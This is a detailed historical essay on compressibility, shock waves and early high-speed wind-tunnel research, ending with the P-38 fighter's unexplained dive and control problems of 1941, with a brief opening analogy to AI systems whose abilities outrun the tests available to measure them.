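# Compressibility and transonic flight problems in 1940s aircraft, and what they suggest about testing AI systems

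## The speed of sound, lift and how an aircraft is kept in balance

Compressibility is the tendency of air to change density when its speed and pressure change. Designers could mostly ignore it until the late 1930s because their aircraft flew too slowly for it to matter. In the early 1940s, fighters began to dive at roughly 65 to 85 percent of the speed of sound. Shock waves formed on their wings, the controls stopped working as pilots expected, and some pilots could not pull out before the aircraft broke up or hit the ground. Engineers struggled to reproduce these conditions because the wind tunnels of the day choked, or reached their maximum test speed, in much the same range. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when a system's abilities exceed what the available tests can measure.

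### Density, temperature and Mach number

Air flowing past a slow aircraft changes direction and speed, but its density hardly changes, much like water. Engineers call such a flow incompressible. John D. Anderson, a historian of aerodynamics writing in Spencer's *A Wartime Necessity* (2024), puts the limit at about 350 mph, below which the density around an aircraft varies by no more than about 5 percent. NASA puts it at about 250 mph. The textbook chapter *Some Fundamental Aspects of Compressible Flow* gives half the speed of sound as a rough guide and adds that the limit depends on the accuracy needed. The figures differ because the changes in density grow gradually with speed.

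What does change is the weight of one term. The Mach number, M, is an aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound, and NASA's *Role of the Mach Number* gives the relation between a small change in the speed of the air, V, and the resulting change in its density, ρ:

dρ/ρ = −M² × dV/V

At 350 mph near sea level M is 0.46 and M² is about 0.21. If the air speeds up by a quarter as it passes over the wing, its density falls by roughly 5 percent, which agrees with Anderson's figure. At Mach 0.8 the same speeding-up thins the air by about 16 percent. (Both are approximations, since the relation holds exactly only for small changes.)

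Sound is a pressure disturbance that air molecules pass on by colliding. Molecules move faster in warmer air, so the speed of sound in flight depends almost entirely on temperature. LibreTexts' *Speed of sound* gives it as a = √(γRT), where T is the absolute temperature, γ is 1.4 for air and R is 287.05 joules per kilogram per kelvin. On a standard day, the speed of sound is 340 metres per second (761 mph) at sea level, where T is 288 K, and 303 metres per second (678 mph) at 30,000 feet, where T is about 229 K.

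The same Mach number corresponds to different speeds at different heights. Mach 0.68 is 518 mph at sea level and 461 mph at 30,000 feet. A pilot who has flown safely at 500 mph near the ground has therefore learned little about flying at 500 mph at altitude.

### Lift, drag and the air over the wing

In steady level flight lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. Lift and drag both grow with dynamic pressure, q, which is half the air's density times the square of the speed. Engineers divide the forces by q and by the wing area, and the results are the lift coefficient and the drag coefficient:

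lift = q × wing area × lift coefficient

The coefficients remove the obvious effects of size, speed and air density, leaving the effects of the aircraft's shape and its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lockheed's twin-engined P-38 fighter, for example, had 45 pounds of weight on each square foot of wing. At 340 mph and 30,000 feet, q is about 110 pounds per square foot, so level flight needs a lift coefficient of about 0.41.

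Dynamic pressure also very nearly determines the reading on the pilot's airspeed indicator, so the indicator reads well below the true speed in thin air. A Mach limit therefore corresponds to a different reading at every height. A memo on dive tests of the P-51D Mustang, transcribed by Williams, recommended a limit of Mach 0.80, which was an indicated 425 mph at 20,000 feet and only 275 mph at 40,000 feet.

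A wing produces lift by making air move faster above it than below it. The wing's thickness narrows the passage for the air, which speeds up because the same mass has to get through each second. Tilting the wing to a higher angle of attack speeds up the air on top further and slows the air underneath. Faster air has lower pressure, and the pressure difference between the two surfaces is the lift. The air on top of the wing therefore moves faster, relative to the aircraft, than the aircraft moves through the atmosphere.

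Some of this air therefore reaches the speed of sound before the aircraft does. The critical Mach number is the flight Mach number at which that first happens anywhere on the aircraft. *From Propellers to Jets in Fighter Aircraft Design*, a 1978 survey by the Lockheed engineer Foss, gives the company's estimate for the P-38 as 0.68. At 30,000 feet, an aircraft at that Mach number flies at 461 mph, while air somewhere on its surface moves at about 647 mph, the local speed of sound. The speed of sound in the surrounding atmosphere is slightly higher, at 678 mph, because air cools as it speeds up and sound travels more slowly in cooler air. A thicker wing speeds the air up more and so lowers the critical Mach number. A higher angle of attack also lowers it, which is a problem for a pilot in a dive, who must raise the angle of attack to pull out.

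Above the critical Mach number, a pocket of air over the wing moves faster than sound and has to slow down before it leaves the trailing edge. Pressure disturbances from behind cannot travel upstream into this supersonic air, so they pile up at the back of the pocket and form a shock wave. Pressure and density jump across this very thin front, and the supersonic flow slows down. The transonic range, roughly Mach 0.8 to 1.2, is the range of speeds in which subsonic and supersonic flow exist side by side around an aircraft.

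Much of the shock's harm comes from its effect on the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the skin that friction has slowed. Air in this layer has little momentum, and the sudden rise in pressure across the shock can stop or reverse it. The flow outside then leaves the surface, which engineers call separation. Separation also happens in an ordinary stall, when a pilot raises the nose too far at low speed, but a shock wave can cause it at a small angle of attack. The resulting loss of lift and rise in drag is called the compressibility burble, or shock stall.

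The rise in drag is large. Gasich and Clousing (1945), of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which later became NASA, reported on dives in an instrumented P-39, a single-engined Bell fighter, in *Flight Investigation of the Variation of Drag Coefficient with Mach Number*. The drag coefficient was 0.022 at low speed, began to climb at Mach 0.62 and was almost three times as high at Mach 0.80. They calculated a critical Mach number of about 0.68 over the inner part of the wing and about 0.59 near the tip. Drag was therefore rising before most of the wing had reached its critical Mach number, and they thought shock waves on parts such as the canopy and the duct entrances probably contributed.

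### How the tail holds the aircraft steady

An aircraft can tumble even when lift equals weight, because forces that do not act through its centre of gravity turn the nose up or down. The aircraft is in trim when these turning effects, called pitching moments, cancel. Most of the adjustment comes from the horizontal tail. On a typical fighter of the period, the tail's larger front part, the stabiliser, stayed at one setting in flight, and the pilot moved the hinged rear part, the elevator. Pulling the stick back raises the elevator, which pushes the tail down and brings the nose up. The wing then meets the air at a larger angle, so lift exceeds weight and the flight path curves upward.

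The tail also has to keep the aircraft steady when the pilot does nothing. Hood and Allen (1943) explain how in *The Problem of Longitudinal Stability and Control at High Speeds*, a wartime bulletin from the NACA's Ames laboratory in California. A wing's lift acts roughly a quarter of the way back from its leading edge, and the centre of gravity usually lies a little behind that point. If a gust lifts the nose, the wing's extra lift tends to raise it further. The tail also meets the air at a larger angle and gains lift, and because it sits far behind the centre of gravity, this lift pushes the nose back down.

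Downwash weakens this correction. A lifting wing deflects air downward, and the tail flies in that deflected air:

tail's angle to the air = aircraft's angle of attack + stabiliser setting − downwash angle

Suppose a gust raises the nose by one degree and the extra lift increases the downwash by 0.4 degrees. The tail then feels a change of only 0.6 degrees. In the simplified form that Hood and Allen used, the tail's contribution to stability is

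(S_t × l_t)/(S_w × c_w) × (a_t/a_w) × (1 − dε/dα)

Here S_t and S_w are the areas of the tail and wing, l_t is the distance from the centre of gravity to the tail, and c_w is the wing's average chord, its depth from front to back. The slopes a_t and a_w are the increases in the lift coefficients of the tail and wing per degree, and dε/dα is the change in downwash per degree of angle of attack, which is 0.4 in the example.

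The designer fixes the areas and distances, but the slopes and the downwash depend on how the air flows. They change above the wing's critical Mach number, and this causes Mach tuck, the nose-down pitching that steepened the dives. Even without tuck, the more strongly an aircraft returns to its trimmed angle, the more elevator the pilot needs to hold it at any other angle.

### What a wind tunnel measures

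A wind tunnel blows air past a stationary model. Engineers measure the lift, drag and pitching moment with a balance, and often the pressure at small holes in the model's surface. They convert the forces into coefficients, which they apply to the full-size aircraft. This works only if the air flows around the model in the same pattern as around the aircraft, and the same shape alone does not ensure that.

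A model test has to match the aircraft's Mach number, which governs where shock waves form. Ideally, it also matches the Reynolds number, which is the air's density times speed times length, divided by the air's viscosity. The Reynolds number measures the air's momentum relative to friction, and it governs how thick the boundary layer is and how readily it separates. The original P-38 design had an average chord of about 6.3 feet, which gives a Reynolds number of about 12 million at Mach 0.68 and 30,000 feet. A one-sixth-scale model in the same air at the same speed has a Reynolds number of 2 million.

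Blowing six times faster would restore the Reynolds number but make the Mach number wrong. Denser air raises the Reynolds number without changing the Mach number, so the NACA had a tunnel inside a tank at 20 atmospheres, though it was not a high-speed tunnel. Engineers generally accepted the wrong Reynolds number in the high-speed tests of the 1940s. Since a shock wave does its harm through the boundary layer, they were least sure of the friction effects where these mattered most. Foss wrote that scale effect was "still a big unknown" during the development of Lockheed's first jet fighter in 1943. Turner, Steffen and Clousing (1946), in *Compressibility Effects on the Longitudinal Stability and Control of a Pursuit-Type Airplane*, valued tunnel results for indicating problems and possible solutions, but held that a complete picture had to come from flight. Their own tests included vertical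 dives from about 34,000 feet to about Mach 0.80, with a return to level flight at 12,000 feet.

### Mach number during a dive

Pearson (1937), in *Charts Expressing the Time, Velocity, and Altitude Relations for an Airplane Diving*, gave the acceleration in a vertical dive, in feet per second squared, as

a = 32.2 × (1 − q/q_u)

where q_u is the dynamic pressure at terminal velocity, the speed at which drag equals weight. Early in the dive q is small and the aircraft falls almost as if in a vacuum, gaining some 130 mph in six seconds. Pearson thought the error from compressibility small up to 500 mph, provided the angle of attack was small. That speed is Mach 0.66 at sea level and Mach 0.74 at 30,000 feet, so for a wing with a critical Mach number of 0.68 it lies on the safe side at one height and well past the limit at the other.

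Hood and Allen considered a hypothetical fighter with 30 pounds of weight per square foot of wing and a critical Mach number of 0.70. They assumed that its drag coefficient rose from 0.018 at Mach 0.70 to 0.045 at Mach 0.78, and that the pilot lost adequate control above Mach 0.78. The drag at Mach 0.78 can then be calculated for each height from the air pressure in the standard atmosphere.

| Altitude (feet) | Speed at Mach 0.78 (mph) | Drag per square foot of wing (pounds) |
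|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 529 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 551 | 19 |
| 8,500 | 576 | 30 |
| Sea level | 594 | 41 |

In a vertical dive at Mach 0.78, drag at 30,000 feet is well under half the aircraft's weight, so the aircraft keeps accelerating. At 8,500 feet drag equals weight. Below that height the aircraft cannot hold Mach 0.78, and if it arrives faster it slows. Hood and Allen also calculated that this aircraft could pass Mach 0.78 in a vertical dive begun at 400 mph only if the dive started above 20,000 feet.

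Temperature works in the same direction. An aircraft that held a steady 518 mph all the way down would go from Mach 0.76 at 30,000 feet to Mach 0.68 at sea level, because sound travels faster in warmer air. The highest Mach number therefore comes fairly early in a long dive, while the indicated airspeed may still be rising. In one of the P-39 dives, from 30,000 feet, the indicated speed peaked at 464 mph at 12,500 feet, which was about Mach 0.75. The highest Mach number of the dive, 0.765, must have come higher up.

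This is why some pilots who had no control at high altitude regained it lower down, as Hood and Allen noted from several reports. The altitude at which they regained it depended on how much weight each square foot of wing carried. With the P-38's 45 pounds per square foot instead of 30, and the same drag coefficient, drag at Mach 0.78 would be less than weight even at sea level. This calculation is only an illustration, because the real P-38 had a different drag curve. Hood and Allen also distinguished between light and heavy wing loadings. They thought designers could raise the critical Mach number of lightly loaded, low-altitude aircraft beyond the speeds they could reach, but probably could not do so for heavily loaded, high-altitude aircraft, because the wings would have to be impracticably thin.

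## What laboratories knew before fighters met the problem, 1918 to 1938

Propellers ran into compressibility about twenty years before wings did. A propeller blade is a rotating wing whose tip moves much faster than the aircraft. The tip of a nine-foot propeller at 1,800 revolutions per minute moves at 848 feet per second, about Mach 0.76, before adding the aircraft's forward speed, which was about 130 mph for fighters of 1918. Designers liked to mount the propeller directly on the engine's crankshaft to save the weight of a gearbox, so faster-running engines brought the tips closer to the speed of sound.

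Engineers expected trouble near the speed of sound because of what they knew about projectiles. The English ballistics expert Benjamin Robins found in the 1740s that the drag on a shot, which normally grows with the square of its speed, grows with roughly the cube near the speed of sound. In 1887 the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach photographed the shock wave in front of a bullet. But a bullet needs no lift, and nobody measured what happens to lift at such speeds until 1918.

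In his history *The High-Speed Frontier* (1980), Becker, an engineer who joined the NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia in 1936, credits the British researcher Lynam with the first evidence from propellers. Lynam spun a model propeller with walnut blades in still air until the tips slightly exceeded the speed of sound. He found less thrust and more blade drag, but his tests could not show what the air was doing.

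### Tests of propeller sections

Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, engineers at the US Army's McCook Field in Dayton, Ohio, took a different approach. They held a piece of blade still and blew fast air past it. No wind tunnel could do this in 1918, so they built one, with a throat 14 inches across and a 200-horsepower motor. With a model in place it reached about 675 feet per second, or Mach 0.64. (They never worked out this speed correctly, because they used the density of the air in the room and not that of the air in the throat.)

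Above a certain speed the lift coefficient dropped sharply, and the drop came at lower speeds on thick sections and at high angles of attack. Caldwell and Fales called this speed the critical speed and the change in the flow the burble. Their critical speed, at which the measured forces break down, usually comes somewhat after the critical Mach number. They did not mention the speed of sound. Their report included a theory by George de Bothezat, an aerodynamicist formerly of Petrograd, that air leaves the blade when the shear stress in it passes a limit, but later researchers did not take this up.

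The American inventor S. Albert Reed came to the subject through acoustics. In 1916, while spinning metal arms to produce high-pitched sound, he noticed that the arms could be very thin because centrifugal force kept them stiff. At 1,500 feet per second, an ounce of metal at the tip pulls outward with a force of about a ton. Reed used this principle to make thin, sharp-edged propellers. In *Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound*, Reed (1922) reported tests at tip speeds from 700 to 1,550 feet per second. Becker puts the top speed at nearly 1.5 times the speed of sound, though on a standard day it would be closer to 1.4.

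Thrust kept its usual relation to tip speed below and above the speed of sound. Reed concluded that there was no inherent critical point, and that the British losses came from blades unsuited to high speed. One aircraft reached 106 to 108 mph with a Reed propeller and 96 mph with the usual wooden one.

Reed was right about the remedy, but his evidence was too weak to support his conclusion about the physics. He measured whole propellers, and only the end of a blade moves at tip speed. He tried to isolate the outer part by cutting 2.5 inches off each blade of a 22-inch propeller and comparing the results, but he published little data. By contrast, a British test of a thicker propeller, with a tip section 10 percent as thick as its chord, found that losses began at Mach 0.78 and that its efficiency had fallen from 0.67 to 0.36 by Mach 1.08.

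The NACA then paid the National Bureau of Standards to measure blade sections at higher speeds than McCook Field could reach. Lyman Briggs and Hugh Dryden, physicists at the Bureau, borrowed a 5,000-horsepower compressor at a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and put their models in a jet of air 12 inches across. They often had to work during General Electric's own tests on the machine, when they could not control the speed. Dryden later recalled that the jet had temporarily deafened them both.

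In *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Airfoils at High Speeds* (1925), Briggs, Hull and Dryden reported tests of six steel sections, with thicknesses of 10 to 20 percent of the chord, at 550 to 1,000 feet per second. Near zero angle of attack, the thickest section kept a steady lift coefficient up to about Mach 0.65, above which its lift fell very rapidly. Thinner sections kept a steady lift coefficient to higher speeds, and the thinnest showed little change at low angles over the range tested. The drag coefficient rose, and the centre of pressure, the point at which the air's force effectively acts, moved back toward the trailing edge.

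The three physicists put the uncertainty in the measured forces at about 2 percent, but warned of larger, unknown errors in applying the numbers to a real wing, because the jet was narrow and its edges affected the flow. Their results showed the same trends as McCook Field's, but the numbers did not match. Becker and Anderson both credit Caldwell and Fales with finding a rise in drag as well as a loss of lift, but Briggs and colleagues wrote that McCook Field had obtained no drag measurements, so the loss of lift is the safer claim.

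They also suggested that drag would rise once the air reached the speed of sound at any point on the wing, which would explain why wing sections that were thick or set at high angles failed first. This is the idea behind the critical Mach number.

In their follow-up study, *Pressure distribution over airfoils at high speeds* (1927), Briggs and Dryden looked for what went wrong on the airfoil's surface. The Lynn compressor was no longer available, so they used a jet only two inches across at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, which could reach Mach 1.08. Each small model had room for only two pressure holes, so they made seven models, identical except for the position of the holes, according to Anderson's chapter in Spencer.

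Above the critical speed, the pressure on the upper surface rose abruptly at a point between a third and half of the way back from the leading edge, then stayed nearly level. Stalled wings show the same pattern at low speed, but these models were at small angles of attack, some at zero. When Briggs and Dryden painted the surface with pigmented oil, the oil collected in a line where the flow was separating. The separation explained the loss of lift, but they could not say what caused it.

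The experimenters probably missed the shock wave because they wrongly assumed that the pressure over a wing could not fall below the value at which air reaches the speed of sound, except in pockets of dead air. This assumption ruled out the supersonic flow that produces the shock. Becker finds clear signs of supersonic flow in their data, but the pressure-measuring holes over the rear of the wing were a quarter of a chord apart, too far to locate a shock.

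By then propeller makers had a solution. Thin metal tips, gearing and, later, variable-pitch blades prevented serious compressibility problems at any aircraft speed people foresaw in 1925. Most of the researchers moved on to other work.

### A correction that fails at the burble

The NACA decided in 1927 to build its own high-speed tunnel at Langley. John Stack, who arrived from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 1928, became its main researcher, under the engineer Eastman Jacobs. Langley's 20-atmosphere tunnel had to release its air whenever engineers changed the model, and they used the escaping jet to drag outside air through the new tunnel for about a minute.

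The first design had an open test section, and the flow pulsated violently. Stack and Jacobs enclosed it and got results, but in late 1929 the British theorist G. I. Taylor examined them, and his own calculations seemed to cast doubt on them. Stack and Jacobs never published the data and spent roughly two more years rebuilding the tunnel. Becker thinks the data were sound up to the speed at which the tunnel choked. He also thinks the 1929 tunnel could have revealed the shock wave about five years earlier if Langley had tried to understand the flow before collecting figures for designers. He was judging in hindsight and had not yet joined Langley in 1929, though he interviewed people who were there.

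In *The N.A.C.A. High-Speed Wind Tunnel* (1933), Stack reported the first results from the rebuilt tunnel, where he had tested six propeller sections. Lift, drag and pitching moment coefficients all increased a little with speed until what Stack called the compressibility burble, when lift fell markedly and drag rose quickly. Below the burble, the increase in lift agreed with theoretical work by Hermann Glauert in Britain and Jakob Ackeret in Switzerland.

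Glauert's result, now usually called the Prandtl-Glauert correction because the German aerodynamicist Ludwig Prandtl had also found it, is

lift coefficient at Mach M = low-speed lift coefficient / √(1 − M²)

The effect occurs because air thins as it speeds up. In a narrowing duct at low speed, a 1 percent reduction in area speeds the air up by 1 percent. At Mach 0.6 the air also thins, so it takes up more room and speeds up by 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.6 percent. The effect is weaker around a wing, where there is no outer wall and the air can move aside.

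For a thin wing at a small angle, let φ be the velocity potential of the disturbance that the wing causes, which means that its slope in any direction gives the extra air speed in that direction. With x measured along the stream and y across it, the approximate equation is

(1 − M²) ∂²φ/∂x² + ∂²φ/∂y² = 0

Replacing y with y√(1 − M²) turns this into the equation for incompressible flow, which engineers could already solve. The wing still has to turn the air through the same angle, and in the new coordinates this takes a disturbance 1/√(1 − M²) times as large. The surface pressures, and therefore the lift, grow by the same factor.

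| Mach number | Correction factor | Predicted lift coefficient, if 0.40 at low speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.92 |

The derivation assumes small disturbances and air that moves slower than sound everywhere. It also ignores friction, so it has no boundary layer that could separate. All of these assumptions fail at the burble. The thickest of the Bureau of Standards sections lost lift rapidly above Mach 0.65, a speed at which the formula predicts 32 percent more lift than at low speed. The British propeller tests suggested that a 10-percent-thick section gained lift until about Mach 0.8 and then probably lost it. So the formula gets the direction of the change wrong as well as the size. It also does not show the speed at which this happens, because the predicted lift keeps rising until it becomes infinite at Mach 1.

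### Photographs of the shock wave

Stack later wrote that by 1933 the Langley group had "exhausted its intuition" about how to improve its aerofoils. Jacobs, an amateur astronomer, suggested a schlieren apparatus, which is related to a test astronomers use on telescope mirrors. Light bends slightly where the density of air changes. The apparatus focuses a beam to a point and blocks part of it with a sharp edge, so that bent light shows up as a lighter or darker streak. The group built one from reading-glass lenses and a spark lamp, following a schematic in a physics textbook.

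They began with a cylinder about half an inch thick. Shock waves appeared on it, with separated flow behind them, when the stream was moving at only about 0.6 times the speed of sound. People came from all over the laboratory to look. Theodore Theodorsen, Langley's leading theorist, objected that the stream was subsonic and that the apparent shocks must be an "optical illusion". He had overlooked that air speeds up as it passes the cylinder. His colleagues teased him about the mistake, and at the 1936 staff dinner Stack played him in a skit, imitating his Norwegian accent.

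In 1934 Stack and Jacobs photographed the flow past an aerofoil. The photographs showed that a shock wave formed shortly after the air reached the speed of sound locally, and that the boundary layer separated where the shock met the surface. This explained the plateau of pressure that Briggs and Dryden had found. In a new 24-inch tunnel, which cost about $12,000 and took about a year to build, Langley could then photograph the flow and measure pressures at the same time on a model with a five-inch chord. Stack's 1938 paper, *The Compressibility Burble and the Effect of Compressibility on Pressures and Forces*, gives the full account of these tests, including measurements of the pressure lost in the air behind the wing.

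Jacobs first showed the photographs in the autumn of 1935 at the fifth Volta conference in Rome, an invitation-only meeting on high-speed flight. The German aerodynamicist Adolf Busemann proposed the swept wing at the same meeting. Jacobs apologised for the quality of the pictures, which the tunnel's bent celluloid windows had spoiled. He also showed how to estimate a wing's critical Mach number from a low-speed test, which was probably the most useful part of his talk for designers.

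The method compares two pressures. Engineers express the suction at a point on the wing as a pressure coefficient, the local pressure minus the atmospheric pressure, divided by the dynamic pressure. At a flight Mach number M, the air reaches the speed of sound where this coefficient is

(1.43 / M²) × [((1 + 0.2M²) / 1.2)^3.5 − 1]

The usual calculation scales up the strongest suction measured at low speed by the Prandtl-Glauert factor and finds the Mach number at which it equals the suction needed for the local air to reach the speed of sound. A wing on which the air at low speed moves at most 12 percent faster than the aircraft has a critical Mach number of about 0.80. The figure falls to 0.70 if the air moves 25 percent faster, and to 0.60 at 43 percent. A designer could therefore find the critical Mach number from tests in an ordinary tunnel, and could raise it by choosing a shape that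 sped the air up less. The method could not predict the forces beyond that point, because the Prandtl-Glauert correction no longer holds there.

### Why designers were slow to use it

Few aircraft needed the information when the laboratories first produced it. The fastest fighters of 1927 flew at about 200 mph, or about Mach 0.26 at sea level. In 1931 a British Supermarine racing seaplane set a record of 401.5 mph, about Mach 0.53. Stack cited racing aircraft when he warned in January 1934 that the fastest aeroplanes were approaching 60 percent of the speed of sound. But Becker recalled that in 1936 he and his colleagues thought such racers too unlike any practical aircraft to matter much. The DC-3 airliner, then new, cruised at about 160 mph.

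Langley also saw compressibility mainly as a limit on top speed. When Becker arrived in 1936, his supervisor told him that aircraft would probably never go much beyond 550 mph, because the rise in drag would be "like throwing out an anchor". The laboratory aimed to help designers get as close to that speed as possible. Treating compressibility as a speed limit was reasonable for level flight, where an aircraft with too much drag fails to go faster. At 400 mph, a 1,000-horsepower engine with an 80-percent-efficient propeller produces about 750 pounds of thrust. In a vertical dive, though, the weight of a 7,500-pound fighter alone pulls it forward with ten times that force. A limit in miles per hour also did not account for the effect of altitude on Mach number.

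The data came mostly from tests of isolated parts. The early tests used lengths of blade or wing that spanned the jet or tunnel, with no fuselage or tail. They showed the centre of pressure moving back, which tends to push the nose down, but they could not show what the tail would do when the wing lost lift and the downwash changed. Even Langley's large 8-foot tunnel, which opened in 1936, was at first meant to supply "accurate component data for designers". Elton Miller, the head of aerodynamics, told the staff that he wanted "nothing spectacular, just good sound data", and Becker recalled that some of the livelier engineers disliked this.

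In 1938 Langley tested a model of the whole DC-3 at up to 450 mph, far faster than the aircraft could fly, partly to dramatise the problem. Drag on the engine cowlings began to rise at about 350 mph. The engineers also noticed for the first time that the parts affected each other. The fuselage lowered the critical speeds of the wing and cowlings by about 20 mph, so tests of each part alone would have overestimated these speeds.

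Theory gave a designer in 1938 no way to calculate the flow over a wing beyond the burble. Lindsey, who worked with Stack from 1931, said that practically all the group knew about compressible flow at the time came from five or six pages of Glauert's 1926 textbook. Around the speed of sound the equations become nonlinear, which means that engineers cannot add simple solutions together to get complicated ones. Anderson writes that nobody solved them for the range from about Mach 0.8 to 1.2 until computers made numerical solutions possible in the 1970s, while Becker dates valid solutions for Mach 1 and above to the late 1940s.

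Some findings were also published later than others. Stack's warnings were in print by 1934, and Kelly Johnson of Lockheed cited his reports when he proposed the P-38. Between 1936 and 1940 Stack's group developed a family of aerofoils, the 16-series, to raise the critical speed, but the first tests did not appear in the general literature until 1943. Propeller makers adopted the 16-series at once, but it suited wings poorly, partly because its maximum lift was low and it kept its high critical speed over only a narrow range of angles of attack.

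## The P-38 and the first unexplained dives, 1937 to 1941

In February 1937 the US Army Air Corps asked manufacturers for a twin-engined interceptor that could reach 360 mph at altitude and climb to 20,000 feet within six minutes. Lockheed won a prototype contract that June with the P-38, designed by Kelly Johnson, the company's chief research engineer, and his superior, Hall Hibbard. Each engine needed a long radiator, a turbocharger to supply it with air at altitude, and space for a retracted wheel. These made the engine housings so long that they nearly reached the tail, so Johnson extended them into two booms and ran the horizontal tail between them. The pilot sat in a separate pod in the middle of the wing.

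### What Johnson expected

Johnson's proposal to the Air Corps discussed the probable effects of compressibility, according to Anderson's chapter in Spencer. Johnson cited Stack's 1934 NACA note on the compressibility burble and a NACA study by Stack and von Doenhoff of 16 related aerofoils at high speed. Because of the reports' findings on thickness, he gave the P-38 a thinner wing than Lockheed's Super Electra airliner. The Super Electra's wing section was 18 percent as thick as its chord, while the P-38's was 16 percent between the booms and 12 percent outside them.

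In level flight, the P-38 had a reasonable margin below its critical Mach number, which Lockheed estimated at 0.68. This Day in Aviation's *4 November 1941* gives the top speed of the YP-38, the pre-production version, as 405 mph at 10,000 feet, or about Mach 0.55. But a P-38 flying at 350 mph at 30,000 feet, about Mach 0.52, would pass Mach 0.68 after little more than five seconds in a vertical dive.

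Phil Coleman, a Lockheed aerodynamicist who worked with Johnson, calculated how the P-38's speed would change with height in a dive, once with no compressibility effect and once with an assumed one.

The difference is large. Suppose an aircraft had the P-38's 45 pounds of weight per square foot of wing and the P-39's low-speed drag coefficient of 0.022. If that coefficient never changed, drag at sea level would not equal weight until about 890 mph, well above the speed of sound. If it instead tripled by Mach 0.80, as it very nearly did on the P-39, drag at Mach 0.80 would equal weight at about 9,000 feet, and the aircraft would slow down below that height.

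In a calculation like this, compressibility helps the pilot by adding drag that holds the speed down. The calculation treats the aircraft as a weight with drag and assumes that the pilot controls its path. The laboratory reports gave Johnson little reason to doubt this assumption, because they dealt with wing sections with no tail behind them. Anderson writes that the large rise in drag did occur on the P-38 and that Lockheed's design had allowed for it, but the change in pitch and control surprised the company.

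Lockheed also had little chance to learn from the prototype. The Army's project officer, Lieutenant Benjamin Kelsey, first flew it on 27 January 1939, when the flaps vibrated so violently that three of their four support rods failed. Fifteen days later he tried to set a coast-to-coast record, lost power on the approach to Mitchel Field in New York, and wrecked the aircraft on a golf course. Kelsey thought the loss sped up the programme by cutting short the first series of tests. No other P-38 flew for 19 months. By the time the first YP-38 took off in September 1940, the Army, the British and the French had ordered more than 700 production aircraft.

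### The dives of 1941

The earliest well-documented dive took place in May 1941, when Major Signa Gilkey, an Army test pilot, lost control of a YP-38 at high speed. He stayed with the aircraft instead of bailing out, and in denser air he gradually brought the nose up with the elevator trim. Plane & Pilot's *Why Were P-38s Falling From The Sky?* dates the discovery of the problem to this flight. Anderson does not mention Gilkey. His account begins that summer, when Lockheed started test dives to check Coleman's predictions and some of its pilots could not pull out however hard they pulled on the stick. The two accounts are compatible if Gilkey's dive came first, but neither source connects them.

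Pilots described much the same sequence each time. The tail began to shake, the nose dropped by itself, the dive steepened, and they could not pull the stick back. One pilot later said that it felt "cast in about two feet of concrete". Sources differ on the speed. Plane & Pilot gives Mach 0.68, Kajal gives 0.65 to 0.75 in *Flight Test Files*, and NASA's *Lockheed P-38 Lightning* associates the effects with dives above Mach 0.75. The figures probably differ partly because they describe different things. Mach 0.68 is the estimated critical Mach number. A pilot feels nothing on reaching it, but the trouble grew worse as the aircraft went beyond it.

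The controls had not jammed. The force needed to hold an elevator at a given angle grows with dynamic pressure, so at the same height a pilot flying twice as fast has to pull about four times as hard. Shock waves on the wing had also changed the flow at the tail, so the aircraft needed far more elevator than usual to raise its nose, and a pilot who could have moved the stick a little further might still have stayed in the dive. Nobody at Lockheed understood this effect of the shock waves in 1941.

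Trim let Gilkey move the elevator despite the heavy stick. A trim tab is a small hinged strip at the back of the elevator, which the pilot sets from the cockpit. When the tab tilts down, the air pushes the elevator up with force the pilot cannot supply by hand. But the tab stays where it is set, so a pilot who wound on a lot of trim at 25,000 feet, where it did very little, would still have it at 10,000 feet, where the elevator worked again. The aircraft could then pull up sharply unless he took the trim off in time.

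The first official response was to train pilots to use trim and to set limits on airspeed. Lockheed's engineers were worried, but they also had to build the aircraft already on order, and the design team had little time for the dive problem until November. The reports also hurt the company's reputation. Late that summer an RAF test pilot at Lockheed's factory in Burbank, California, reported unfavourably on what he called tail flutter. The British tried to cancel all but three of the first 143 aircraft they had ordered, and Lockheed tried to hold them to the contract.

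### Flutter, buffeting and tuck

The RAF pilot made a common misdiagnosis. Engineers in 1941 had several possible explanations for a tail that shook at high speed, and a pilot in a dive could not easily tell them apart. The table lists the differences as engineers now understand them.

| Effect | What happens | How it behaves in a long dive |
|---|---|---|
| Flutter | The tail and elevator vibrate, and each swing takes more energy from the air | Gets worse as the indicated airspeed rises, until something breaks |
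| Buffeting | Turbulent air from the wing or fuselage strikes the tail and shakes it | Lasts as long as the flow ahead of the tail stays separated |
| Mach tuck | The nose pitches steadily down, and the pilot cannot raise it | Eases lower down, as the Mach number falls |

The Army's preferred explanation was flutter, which starts when the movements of a structure and the forces of the air reinforce each other. If the tail bends upward and most of the elevator's weight lies behind its hinge, the elevator lags and its rear edge droops. This adds lift, which pushes the tail further up. The reverse happens as the tail springs back. If the air puts in more energy on each swing than the structure can absorb, the vibration grows until the tail breaks. Designers guard against this with a stiff tail and mass balances, which are weights ahead of the hinge that stop the elevator from lagging.

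Flutter was a sensible first guess. It was a well-known danger, especially on aircraft with flexible, fabric-covered control surfaces, and it appeared at high speed and at the tail. The P-38 also had an unusual tail, stretched between two long booms. Johnson later recalled that Lockheed struggled to persuade people that the trouble came from a basic physical problem, not the aircraft's odd appearance.

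However, the P-38's tail had aluminium skin throughout and was quite rigid, and Johnson had already put large mass balances inside the vertical fins. Lockheed tested the idea by covering one elevator and the fins with metal 63 percent thicker than standard, but the vibration did not change. Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Wolfe, the Army's head of production engineering, then asked for extra mass balances outside the tail, above and below the elevator. Lockheed's pilots flew dangerously steep dives with several arrangements of them. Johnson reported to Wolfe that the shaking was just as violent and the aircraft's tendency to dive was the same in every case.

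These were good tests, because flutter depends on a structure's stiffness and weight distribution, so changing both should have altered the shaking or the speed at which it began. Flutter also could not explain why the nose dropped, since a vibrating tail pushes up about as often as down. And a pilot who regained control at a lower altitude might well do so while his indicated airspeed was still rising, when flutter should have been getting worse. Wolfe still insisted on the external balances, and Lockheed fitted them to every P-38 from then on, although the aircraft never suffered from flutter.

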